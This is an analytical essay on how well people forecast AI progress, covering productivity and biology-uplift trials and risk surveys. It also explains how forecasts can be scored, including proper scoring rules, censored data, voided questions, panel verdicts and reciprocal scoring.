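The economists predicted that AI would reduce the time tasks took by 39%, the machine-learning experts by 38%, and the developers by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been small, but savings as large as any group predicted were very unlikely. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

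They could tell which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, with or without AI. But they misjudged the effect of AI.

This is partly because an AI system can do most of a task and still not save any time. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation or tests that the projects required. This code would pass a benchmark that checks only whether it works, but the developer would still have to add what was missing. In the trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time writing prompts, waiting and checking the output.

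To see how this can slow someone down, imagine a task that takes 60 minutes by hand. Asking an AI to do it and checking the answer takes 25 minutes, and if the answer is unusable, the developer has to start again:

expected time = 25 + (1 − p) × 60

Here p is the chance of a usable answer. The expected time is 73 minutes when p is 20%, 61 minutes when it is 40%, and 49 minutes when it is 60%. Doubling the success rate from 20% to 40% would look like a large advance on a benchmark, but the developer would still finish sooner without AI. A modest further improvement would save time. Forecasting such an effect requires knowing the break-even success rate as well as how good the AI will be.

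### What the 2026 update changed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer AI tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long tasks took in either group.

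METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

Even a small amount of this selection could greatly distort the estimated time saving. If AI saved 4% of the time on the tasks that developers submitted, but half the time on withheld tasks that made up a fifth of their work, the overall saving would be about 13%. Time records were also unreliable for developers who worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR is therefore changing the design, and the update gives no dependable new figure. However, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models have brought "material acceleration".

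The update suggests that the experts may have been too early rather than completely wrong. Their forecast of a 38–39% saving is at the very edge of the interval for returning developers, and the selection problem means the true saving could be higher than METR's estimate. The update doesn't overturn the 2025 result, which was about the AI tools of early 2025.

Developers could apparently also predict, to some extent, where AI would help most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted substantial savings, compared with 6% across the whole sample.

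### A test and a trial in biology

In biology, forecasters underestimated AI on a test and overestimated it in a trial. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 top general forecasters. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had matched a top team by April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts.

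So a forecast can be inaccurate even when a test already exists. The AI Digest participants started from recent scores and forecast about a year ahead, while the biology forecasters had to choose a date that could be many years away.

A trial then examined whether AI helped people in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or the internet and AI for eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three core laboratory tasks. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them:

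| Source | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successful novices in the AI group, but there were only four, compared with five in the internet group. With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure AI's effect precisely. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anything from a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. The forecasters' medians imply a ratio of about 2.3, which is within that range. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but it's less clear that they were wrong about how much AI would help.

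The success rates don't capture smaller benefits either. Participants with AI generally got further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues later combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates. But their medians imply that AI would double success, while the virologists' medians imply an increase of only a third. The virologists' largest mistake was expecting far too much of novices, with or without AI.

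Results from other controlled studies are more worrying. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* covers a December 2025 report by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. The institute's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. AI can help more easily with writing a plan than with carrying it out, which may explain part of the difference from the trial.

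One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), suggests that trials may underestimate what AI can do for people, because participants can be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image to it. Companies also released four leading models while the trial was running, so its result was soon out of date.

### From a test score to a forecast of harm

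In the first biology study, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. AI had already matched the top team when the institute surveyed its second group, but that group's median forecast for a similar disaster in 2028 was still 0.3%.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the groups had different members and the second definition also included outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Still, they suggest that forecasters may say in advance that a test result would alarm them, then give it less weight when it arrives. The forecasters may also have learned in the meantime that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

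After the second group learned the trial's results, their median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, which is a very narrow range given that they had just been badly wrong about 2025.

These lower forecasts may be an overcorrection. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the participants' conversations with AI and found that some failures may have come from bad advice, including several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Success rates could rise quickly if bad advice was a large part of the problem, but better advice would help less if the main obstacle was a lack of practical skill.

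### Do the errors run one way?

Forecasts of practical effects have been both too low and too high. Survey participants underestimated how much AI companies would earn and how often OpenAI would raise its risk ratings, but they overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Forecasters also overestimated how much AI would help experienced developers and laboratory novices.

People may underestimate what AI systems and companies will achieve, and overestimate how quickly everyone else will benefit or react. Cybersecurity partly fits this pattern. Scores on Cybench rose faster than participants expected, while RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* found mostly insignificant effects when people used 2025 models to attempt complete operations. However, with only a handful of results, the pattern could easily be due to chance.

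Epoch AI suggests that forecasts of effects suffer from a lack of good data to extrapolate. This fits the two trials, since there were few earlier results like them. It explains the revenue forecast less well, because participants had a starting figure and knew that revenue had been growing quickly.

Even with good data, an effect usually depends on more things than a test score does. The time that AI saves a company depends on how capable the AI is, how much of the work people give it, and how much checking the results need. Suppose a forecaster's typical error is a factor of 1.5 on each of three independent quantities that multiply together. The typical error on the result is then about a factor of 2:

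1.5^√3 ≈ 2.0

A forecaster who predicts every part equally well should therefore give a wider range for the effect than for any single part. The ranges for revenue in the AI Digest survey were too narrow.

### Impressive on one schedule, useful on another?

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argues that AI has become more impressive about as quickly as people who expect human-level AI soon had predicted, but more useful only about as quickly as people who expect it much later had predicted.

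The survey supports the claim about impressiveness, since a group that expected rapid progress forecast most of the benchmarks well. But participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 were at least as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner. Some people with long timelines may expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that high scores mean human-level AI is close.

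Revenue is the main evidence against the claim about usefulness. The three companies' combined revenue grew about 4.8-fold in 2025, faster than even this bullish group had expected. Customers wouldn't normally pay so much more for something that was only slowly becoming useful.

But the developer trial shows why revenue is an imperfect measure. Its participants thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and people who believe that are willing to pay for a subscription. Revenue can also rise because more people use AI, even if it helps each of them no more than before. That would make AI more useful to society as a whole, but it wouldn't show that AI could do harder work.

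The trials fit Patel's claim better, at least for mid-2025, and so does some later evidence. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that scientists used AI a lot but that it helped less in the laboratory.

In software, usefulness seems to have grown faster. METR estimated that experienced developers took 19% more time with AI, then about a year later that they took 18% less, although the second estimate comes from a smaller and more selective group. Kwa (2026) calculates a much larger gain from the eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce each day. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. That is a large assumption, and others at METR disagree with Kwa.

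It matters to forecasters whether AI's usefulness grows more slowly than its test scores or follows them after a delay. Slower growth would keep widening the gap, whereas a delay of about a year would mean that AI will soon be as useful as today's scores suggest. The change in METR's estimates looks more like a delay, but two uncertain results aren't enough to be sure, and laboratory work may differ from software.

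A series of similar trials would provide better evidence. The trial author writing for METR proposes running them about twice a year, and reports that the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, within the cost range of leading biology benchmarks. Regular trials would give forecasters a trend in practical help to extrapolate, as they already have for test scores. Forecasters are also starting to practise forecasting practical effects. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a new round of the AI Digest survey that includes uplift alongside benchmarks, revenue and public opinion.

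## How can a forecast be scored when no test settles it?

Scoring a forecast normally means comparing its probability with what happened. If people can't agree on what happened, the organisers of a survey or tournament need to compare the forecast with something else, such as a panel's verdict or other people's forecasts. Most of these substitutes still go into the ordinary scoring formulas, which have limits even when the outcome is clear.

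### Three scoring rules

For a yes-or-no question, the formula for the Brier score is:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, and a perfect forecast scores 0. The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the log score has no upper limit, so someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, report that the website Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

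Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the best score when they state what they really believe. To see why, take a forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p. The Brier score this forecaster should expect is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecast does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. The expected log score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest when p equals q.

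The gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, is not a proper rule. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance would expect a gap of 0.42 after saying 30% but only 0.30 after saying 0%, so they would do best by pretending to be certain it won't happen. Prizes can also reward dishonest forecasts, even under a proper rule. If only the top few of hundreds of forecasters win anything, exaggerating can improve someone's chance of winning, because an honest forecast rarely finishes first.

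For a quantity, such as a date or a number of votes, forecasters can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or lower, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the result was x or lower and 0 otherwise. The CRPS therefore adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. An honest forecast has the best expected score at each threshold, so it also has the best expected total.

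Here is an invented forecast of when an event will happen, with its scores if the event happens in 2028:

| By the end of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast probability | 10% | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |

The errors add up to 0.31 years. Someone who had been certain of 2030 would have scored 2 years, because the CRPS of a single date is how far off it was.

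### What one gold medal can show

In July 2025, AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities from its 2022 tournament, which lead to these scores:

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of gold by then | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 |
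| Log score | 3.77 | 2.45 |

The superforecasters' penalty is 14% larger than the experts' on the Brier score and 54% larger on the log score. The Brier score depends on how far each forecast was from 100%, and the superforecasters' 2.3% was not much further away than the experts' 8.6%. The difference between their log scores depends on the ratio between the forecasts, and 8.6% is 3.7 times 2.3%. If the superforecasters had said 0.01%, their Brier score would have been only 0.05 worse, but their log score would have risen from 3.77 to 9.21.

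That ratio also measures how strongly the gold medal favours the experts' forecast, and the evidence is modest. Someone who had thought the two probabilities equally likely to be right should now favour the experts' by 3.7 to 1, or 79% to 21%. If AI had fallen short, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better. It would take about 17 such results to offset the gold medal on the Brier score, or about 20 on the log score.

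Over many questions like this one, a forecast of 8.6% beats 2.3% on the Brier score if more than about one event in 18 happens, and on the log score if more than about one in 21 does. Between those two rates, the rules disagree. If exactly 5% of the events happened, the Brier score would favour 2.3% and the log score 8.6%, however many questions there were. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this can happen whenever neither forecaster is perfect, so the organisers have to choose the rule that fits their purpose. The log score is a good choice when wrongly dismissing something as nearly impossible would do serious harm, as with a dangerous ability, but a single careless 0% can ruin a long record if the event happens.

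*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a participant in the project that first identified superforecasters, says it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. A rough calculation shows why. If one forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.02 on average, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across questions, the average over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.01, so the true advantage is only twice the standard error. Forecasts about AI need even more questions, because so many of the outcomes depend on the same advances.

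Organisers can avoid much of this noise in a simulated world because, unlike the real 2025, it can be run more than once. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) have AI systems forecast later events in the strategy game Freeciv. They suggest replaying the game many times from the same position and scoring each forecast against how often the event happened. If a city fell in 9 of 100 replays, an 8.6% forecast would be excellent, although in any single game it would look either slightly wrong or very wrong.

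### Better than what?

A Brier score of 0.1 may be impressive on difficult questions and poor on easy ones, so organisers often compare it with the score of a baseline forecast. *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012), a paper about predicting peak winds, calls the relative improvement a skill score. For rules on which a perfect forecast scores 0, it is:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

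A skill score of 0 means the forecasts were no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they were worse. The average Brier score of 0.146 in the 2018–19 Metaculus tournament gives a skill score of 42% against a baseline of always forecasting 50%. But if a fifth of the events had happened, always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.16, and the participants' skill score against that baseline would have been only 9%.

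Choosing a baseline is harder when an ability has no test. Predicting that a trend will continue requires a series of numbers to extend. Predicting no change is possible, but it gives a new ability a 0% chance of arriving. If the ability did arrive, anyone who had given it even a tiny chance would beat that baseline by an infinite amount under the log score. The median forecast from an earlier survey is a more useful baseline. Beating it by a clear margin over many questions would show that a forecaster had learned something since the survey or had known something the group didn't.

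### When the event hasn't happened yet

Many AI forecasts give a date for a milestone, and most of those dates are still in the future. Survival studies have the same problem when they end while some patients are still alive. Leaving those patients out would limit the results to people who died early. Forecast organisers make the same mistake when they score only the milestones that AI has already reached.

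Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, set out a solution, which is to cut off the forecast at the same point as the data. If an event hasn't happened by the cut-off date c, the log score becomes:

−ln(1 − F(c))

F(c) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by the cut-off, c. The CRPS counts only errors up to that date. If the event in the table above hasn't happened by the end of 2027, the forecaster's CRPS so far is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and the log score is −ln(0.7), or about 0.36.

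A second forecaster might also have said 10% by the end of 2026 and 30% by the end of 2027, but then only 33% by the end of 2030. At the end of 2027 the two have identical scores, although the first thinks the event is close and the second thinks it may never happen. Only the part of a forecast that falls before the cut-off can be judged. Jonkers and colleagues found that methods that fill in the rest from the forecast itself could rank a worse forecast above the correct one.

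Their own method also requires that the cut-off give no extra information about when the event will happen. This holds for a tournament whose end date of 31 December 2027 was fixed in advance, but it may not hold when a question ends early because a company stops publishing a figure. The company may have stopped because the figure was about to change.

### The question that lost its answer

One question in the AI Digest survey for 2025 was whether OpenAI would report, by the end of the year, an AI system with a persuasion risk of "High" or above before safeguards. The rating at the time was "Medium". The median forecast was 40%, according to Epoch AI, while Metaculus' *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* shows a forecast of 15% for the same question. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it didn't fit the new criteria, and the question became void.

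On a literal reading of the question, the answer was "no", because OpenAI never reported a "High" rating. That answer would have given the 15% forecast a better score than the 40% forecast for a reason unrelated to how persuasive AI was. Voiding the question was fairer, but it left the disagreement unsettled.

Whether to void a question is partly a matter of judgement. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) announced in *AI 2025 Forecasts* in May that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would be scored as ambiguous, because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently. But the final results counted it as a "yes". Epoch AI argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard for a "High" rating.

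This decision had a large effect on the record. With the "yes" included, the median forecasts for the three settled ratings have an average Brier score of 0.26. Without it, the average is 0.14. Adding the persuasion question would have changed the 0.26 to 0.23 if the answer were "no" and to 0.28 if it were "yes".

The survey organisers were also flexible in scoring the RE-Bench question. It asked for the best score on all seven of the benchmark's tasks, but the result they used covered only five. A stricter organiser might have voided the question, discarding one of the survey's most accurate forecasts.

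The AI Futures Project explains that Lifland kept his own forecasts anonymous on the leaderboard because he was responsible for these decisions and for the scoring method. Three of his colleagues competed under their own names and finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. There is no sign that he favoured them, but an outsider with no colleagues in the contest would have been a better choice of judge.

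If organisers drop void questions, the record shifts towards whatever is easy to measure. Suppose a forecaster would average a Brier score of 0.10 on 60 questions about benchmarks and 0.30 on 40 questions about vaguer abilities. The average over all 100 would be 0.18. If half of the vaguer questions become void, the average falls to 0.15. If all of them do, it falls to 0.10, and the forecaster seems much better even though no forecast has changed.

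Void questions can distort a record even if they are no harder than the others. Suppose 40 of 100 questions about companies' risk ratings would have come out "yes", but companies void half of those 40 by abolishing the rating. Only 20 of the remaining 80 questions then come out "yes". A forecaster who correctly said 40% every time will look too pessimistic about the risks and score worse than someone who said 25%. There is no evidence that OpenAI removed persuasion to avoid a "High" rating, but if a company did this, it couldn't be detected from scores alone.

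Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing how many questions on each subject they voided. They can also ask forecasters for both the chance that a question will be voided and the chance of a "yes" if it isn't. Organisers can always score the first forecast, and it would show readers which questions forecasters expected to be voided.

### Letting a panel decide

Another way to avoid void questions is to name a judge in advance who can answer whatever happens to the original source. This method, called intersubjective resolution, settles a question by what people say instead of by direct observation. The judge can be a single person, as in the 2022 tournament's question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. But one person may fall ill, lose interest or never comment, so a panel is safer.

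Judges' standards for "good research taste" may still rise along with AI's abilities, so that in 2030 they reject a system they would have accepted in 2026. Judges may also have made forecasts of their own, which gives them a reason to vote for the answer they predicted. A secret ballot protects them from pressure but doesn't remove this incentive. One biased vote hardly changes the result on a panel of 300, but it could matter a great deal on a panel of 15.

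Forecasts are also harder to interpret when no test settles them, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with its LEAP panel. The first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-winning novels and do years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

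Critics on an online forum pointed out that a scenario can be the best match of three without coming true, and the institute quickly agreed to say so. They also pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

To see how far apart the two can be, take a panellist who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The panellist thinks that 85% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario if progress really were rapid, and that 15% would choose it anyway if progress were slower. The expected share is:

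0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%

The institute used a squared-error rule, under which the best answer is this average, 29%. If it had scored the absolute error instead, the best answer would have been the median, 15%. Neither is the 20% that most readers want to know. Another panellist who believes rapid progress is impossible might also answer 29%, because they have a low opinion of the other panellists.

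The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The correction did not fix the underlying data, because at least one superforecaster said he had misread the question and given his own probability instead. Nobody knows how many others did the same.

The institute sensibly asked about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The institute can therefore score the forecasts and reward accuracy. One of its researchers also argued that the problem had no large effect on the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. The critics largely accepted this and noted that they objected to only one of the 18 questions. But readers would have turned to that question first to learn how likely experts thought rapid progress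 was.

One of the critics suggested asking panellists for their own probability as well as for the panel's likely answer, which the institute could score. If panellists also said how they expected the panel to vote under each scenario, readers could see how much of the difference between the two answers came from doubts about the panel.

### Forecasting the other forecasters

A panel's verdict may still be years away, but *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to score forecasts almost immediately. Skilled forecasters work in separate groups, and each person predicts the median forecast of another group. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict that median is to work out the true answer.

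In one example of the danger of rewarding agreement, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Any of these answers wins if everyone gives it, so nobody has a reason to do the extra work.

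This changes if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modelling. They can then win only by matching her, which means doing the modelling too. But the argument assumes that careful work would lead all three to the same number, and careful people get very different answers to questions about advanced AI.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online, who made forecasts for the end of the month about subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. One group competed for prizes based on what actually happened, and another for prizes based on how close they came to a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the prizes went to people chosen at random. The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the control group's average, so more negative numbers are better:

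| Basis for prizes | Middle estimates only | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Chance | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on people's middle estimates and slightly worse on the full range. Both did clearly better than no incentive. However, these questions had answers within four weeks, and the superforecasters whose forecasts the participants were trying to predict were competing for prizes based on those answers. If the question is whether AI will have good research taste in 2040, no such answer ties the superforecasters' forecasts to the truth.

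Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from saying what they think if they believe the others are wrong. For example, an expert in 2022 might have given AI a 20% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 but guessed that superforecasters would say 2%. If scored against superforecasters, the expert should have answered 2%. That answer would have earned a good score for repeating the superforecasters' mistake, which no one could have shown to be a mistake until 2025. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are unlikely to share a bias, but superforecasters had strong records in 2022, mostly on geopolitics, and still underestimated AI.

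Private information creates a similar problem, since forecasters aren't rewarded for using a fact that the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure article but not for the results of an AI company's unreleased model, which everyone outside the company will miss.

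Finally, friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance. Keeping team membership secret makes this harder, as does comparing each forecast with that of a randomly chosen person on another team.

Despite these weaknesses, comparing forecasters with one another can be useful for finding talented people quickly. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* explains that chance adds error when skill is measured against outcomes, whereas a comparison with the group's combined forecast avoids this error and doesn't require waiting. But the few people who forecast better than the group will look like bad forecasters until the outcomes are known. Karger and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on existential risk, recommend using such measures alongside ordinary scores. They would also use these measures to judge things that never have a correct answer, such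 as how informative a question is or how insightful an explanation is.

### Rewarding honest opinions

Two older methods are designed to get honest answers from judges. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an opinion and for a prediction of how many others will share it. People earn more if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

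bonus for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 40% of a group of AI researchers say that an AI system has good research taste, but the group's average prediction was that 25% would. Everyone who said "yes" gets ln(0.40 / 0.25), or 0.47, and everyone who said "no" gets ln(0.60 / 0.75), or −0.22. (The full method averages the predictions in a slightly different way and adds a second reward for predicting the shares accurately.)

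This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who is impressed by an AI system will usually expect more people to be impressed than a sceptic would. So to that person, "yes" seems the answer the group is most likely to have underestimated. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys.

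The method can show what researchers sincerely think, but they may all be wrong. It also needs a fairly large group whose members start from similar assumptions. A minority could try to manipulate it by voting "yes" while predicting that almost nobody else would. They would lose some of the reward for accurate predictions, but a company with a great deal at stake might accept that loss.

Peer prediction is a related method in which judges give only their opinions. The organiser uses one judge's answer to predict another's, and scores the prediction. For example, two judges might each rate an AI system's research plan as good or bad. The organiser knows from experience that the second judge has a 70% chance of calling the plan good if the first thinks it is good, and a 30% chance if the first thinks it is bad.

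When the first judge says "good", the organiser enters a 70% forecast that the second will say "good" too. When the first says "bad", the organiser enters 30%. If the second judge is honest, a first judge who likes the plan can expect these Brier scores:

- After saying "good": 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- After saying "bad": 0.7 × 0.7² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.37

Honesty gives the better score. But if both judges agree to call every plan good, each gets 0.3² = 0.09 every time, which is better than the score for honesty, and the organiser learns nothing. They can do this without meeting, because "good" is an obvious choice for anyone who doesn't want to read the plan. The organiser also has to know the 70% and 30% in advance, which nobody does for a new ability.

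### Scoring in parts

Since each of these methods can fail, a forecaster can agree to be judged by several partial scores. Before anyone knows the results, the organisers should choose a set of questions about the same ability and decide how much each counts. They then score whichever questions get an answer. In the grading of *AI 2027*, a choice about averaging that its authors made afterwards changed the result at least as much as a later round of new evidence did.

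The four research-taste questions from earlier can serve as an example. They covered a best-paper award, a blind contest with professional researchers, the verdict of 15 named researchers, and the choice a leading AI company's managers would make between AI and the world's best researchers. The award has a low weight here because one lucky paper could win it. The forecasts and results are invented:

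| Question | Weight | Forecast | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark event | 10% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Blind contest | 30% | 40% | Void, because nobody held one | None |
| Panel's verdict | 30% | 34% | No | 0.12 |
| Employer's choice | 30% | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The weighted average of the three scores is 0.10. If the contest had taken place, the average would have been 0.12 after a "no" and 0.18 after a "yes". Dropping the void question therefore makes the forecaster look better under either outcome, because a forecast of 40% can never get a very good score. The organisers should publish all three figures. Dropping the question distorts comparisons between forecasters less, since it is removed from everyone's average.

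All four answers arrive around the start of 2030, which is a long time to wait. The organisers can also ask about earlier signs, such as these for the start of 2028:

| Question | Earlier sign | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark event | Has one of the three conferences accepted a paper for which AI chose the question and experiments? | Brier score |
| Blind contest | What is the best AI system's compute multiplier on *TasteVal*, the benchmark for choosing experiments? | CRPS |
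| Panel's verdict | How many of the 15 researchers would already vote "yes"? | CRPS |
| Employer's choice | How many of the five managers would let AI choose every experiment for a single project? | CRPS |

Counting votes gives more information than asking whether they pass a threshold. The panel needs eight votes for a "yes", so seven votes and none would both be a "no". If there were seven votes, a forecaster who had expected about seven would get a far better CRPS than one who had expected none.

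A good score on the early signs may not carry over to the final questions. Someone can be excellent at predicting *TasteVal* results and still be wrong about whether they matter for real research. To test that link, the organisers can ask for conditional forecasts at the start. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that at least four of the 15 researchers will vote "yes" in January 2028. If they do, the forecaster gives the panel a 50% chance of reaching eight votes in 2030, and if they don't, a 10% chance. The overall forecast is then:

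0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%

The organisers can score the 60% in 2028. In 2030 they score either the 50% or the 10%, depending on which condition came true.

They can also ask for a fresh forecast in 2028, right after the vote. If four researchers have voted "yes" and the forecaster now says 30% instead of the promised 50%, there may be a good reason, such as other news in the meantime. But before an AI system matched expert virologists, some forecasters on biological risk said how alarmed they would be if it happened. Other forecasters, asked afterward, seemed less alarmed than that. Comparing each person's promised forecast with the new one would show whether individuals also react less than they said they would, two years before anyone knows how the panel will vote.
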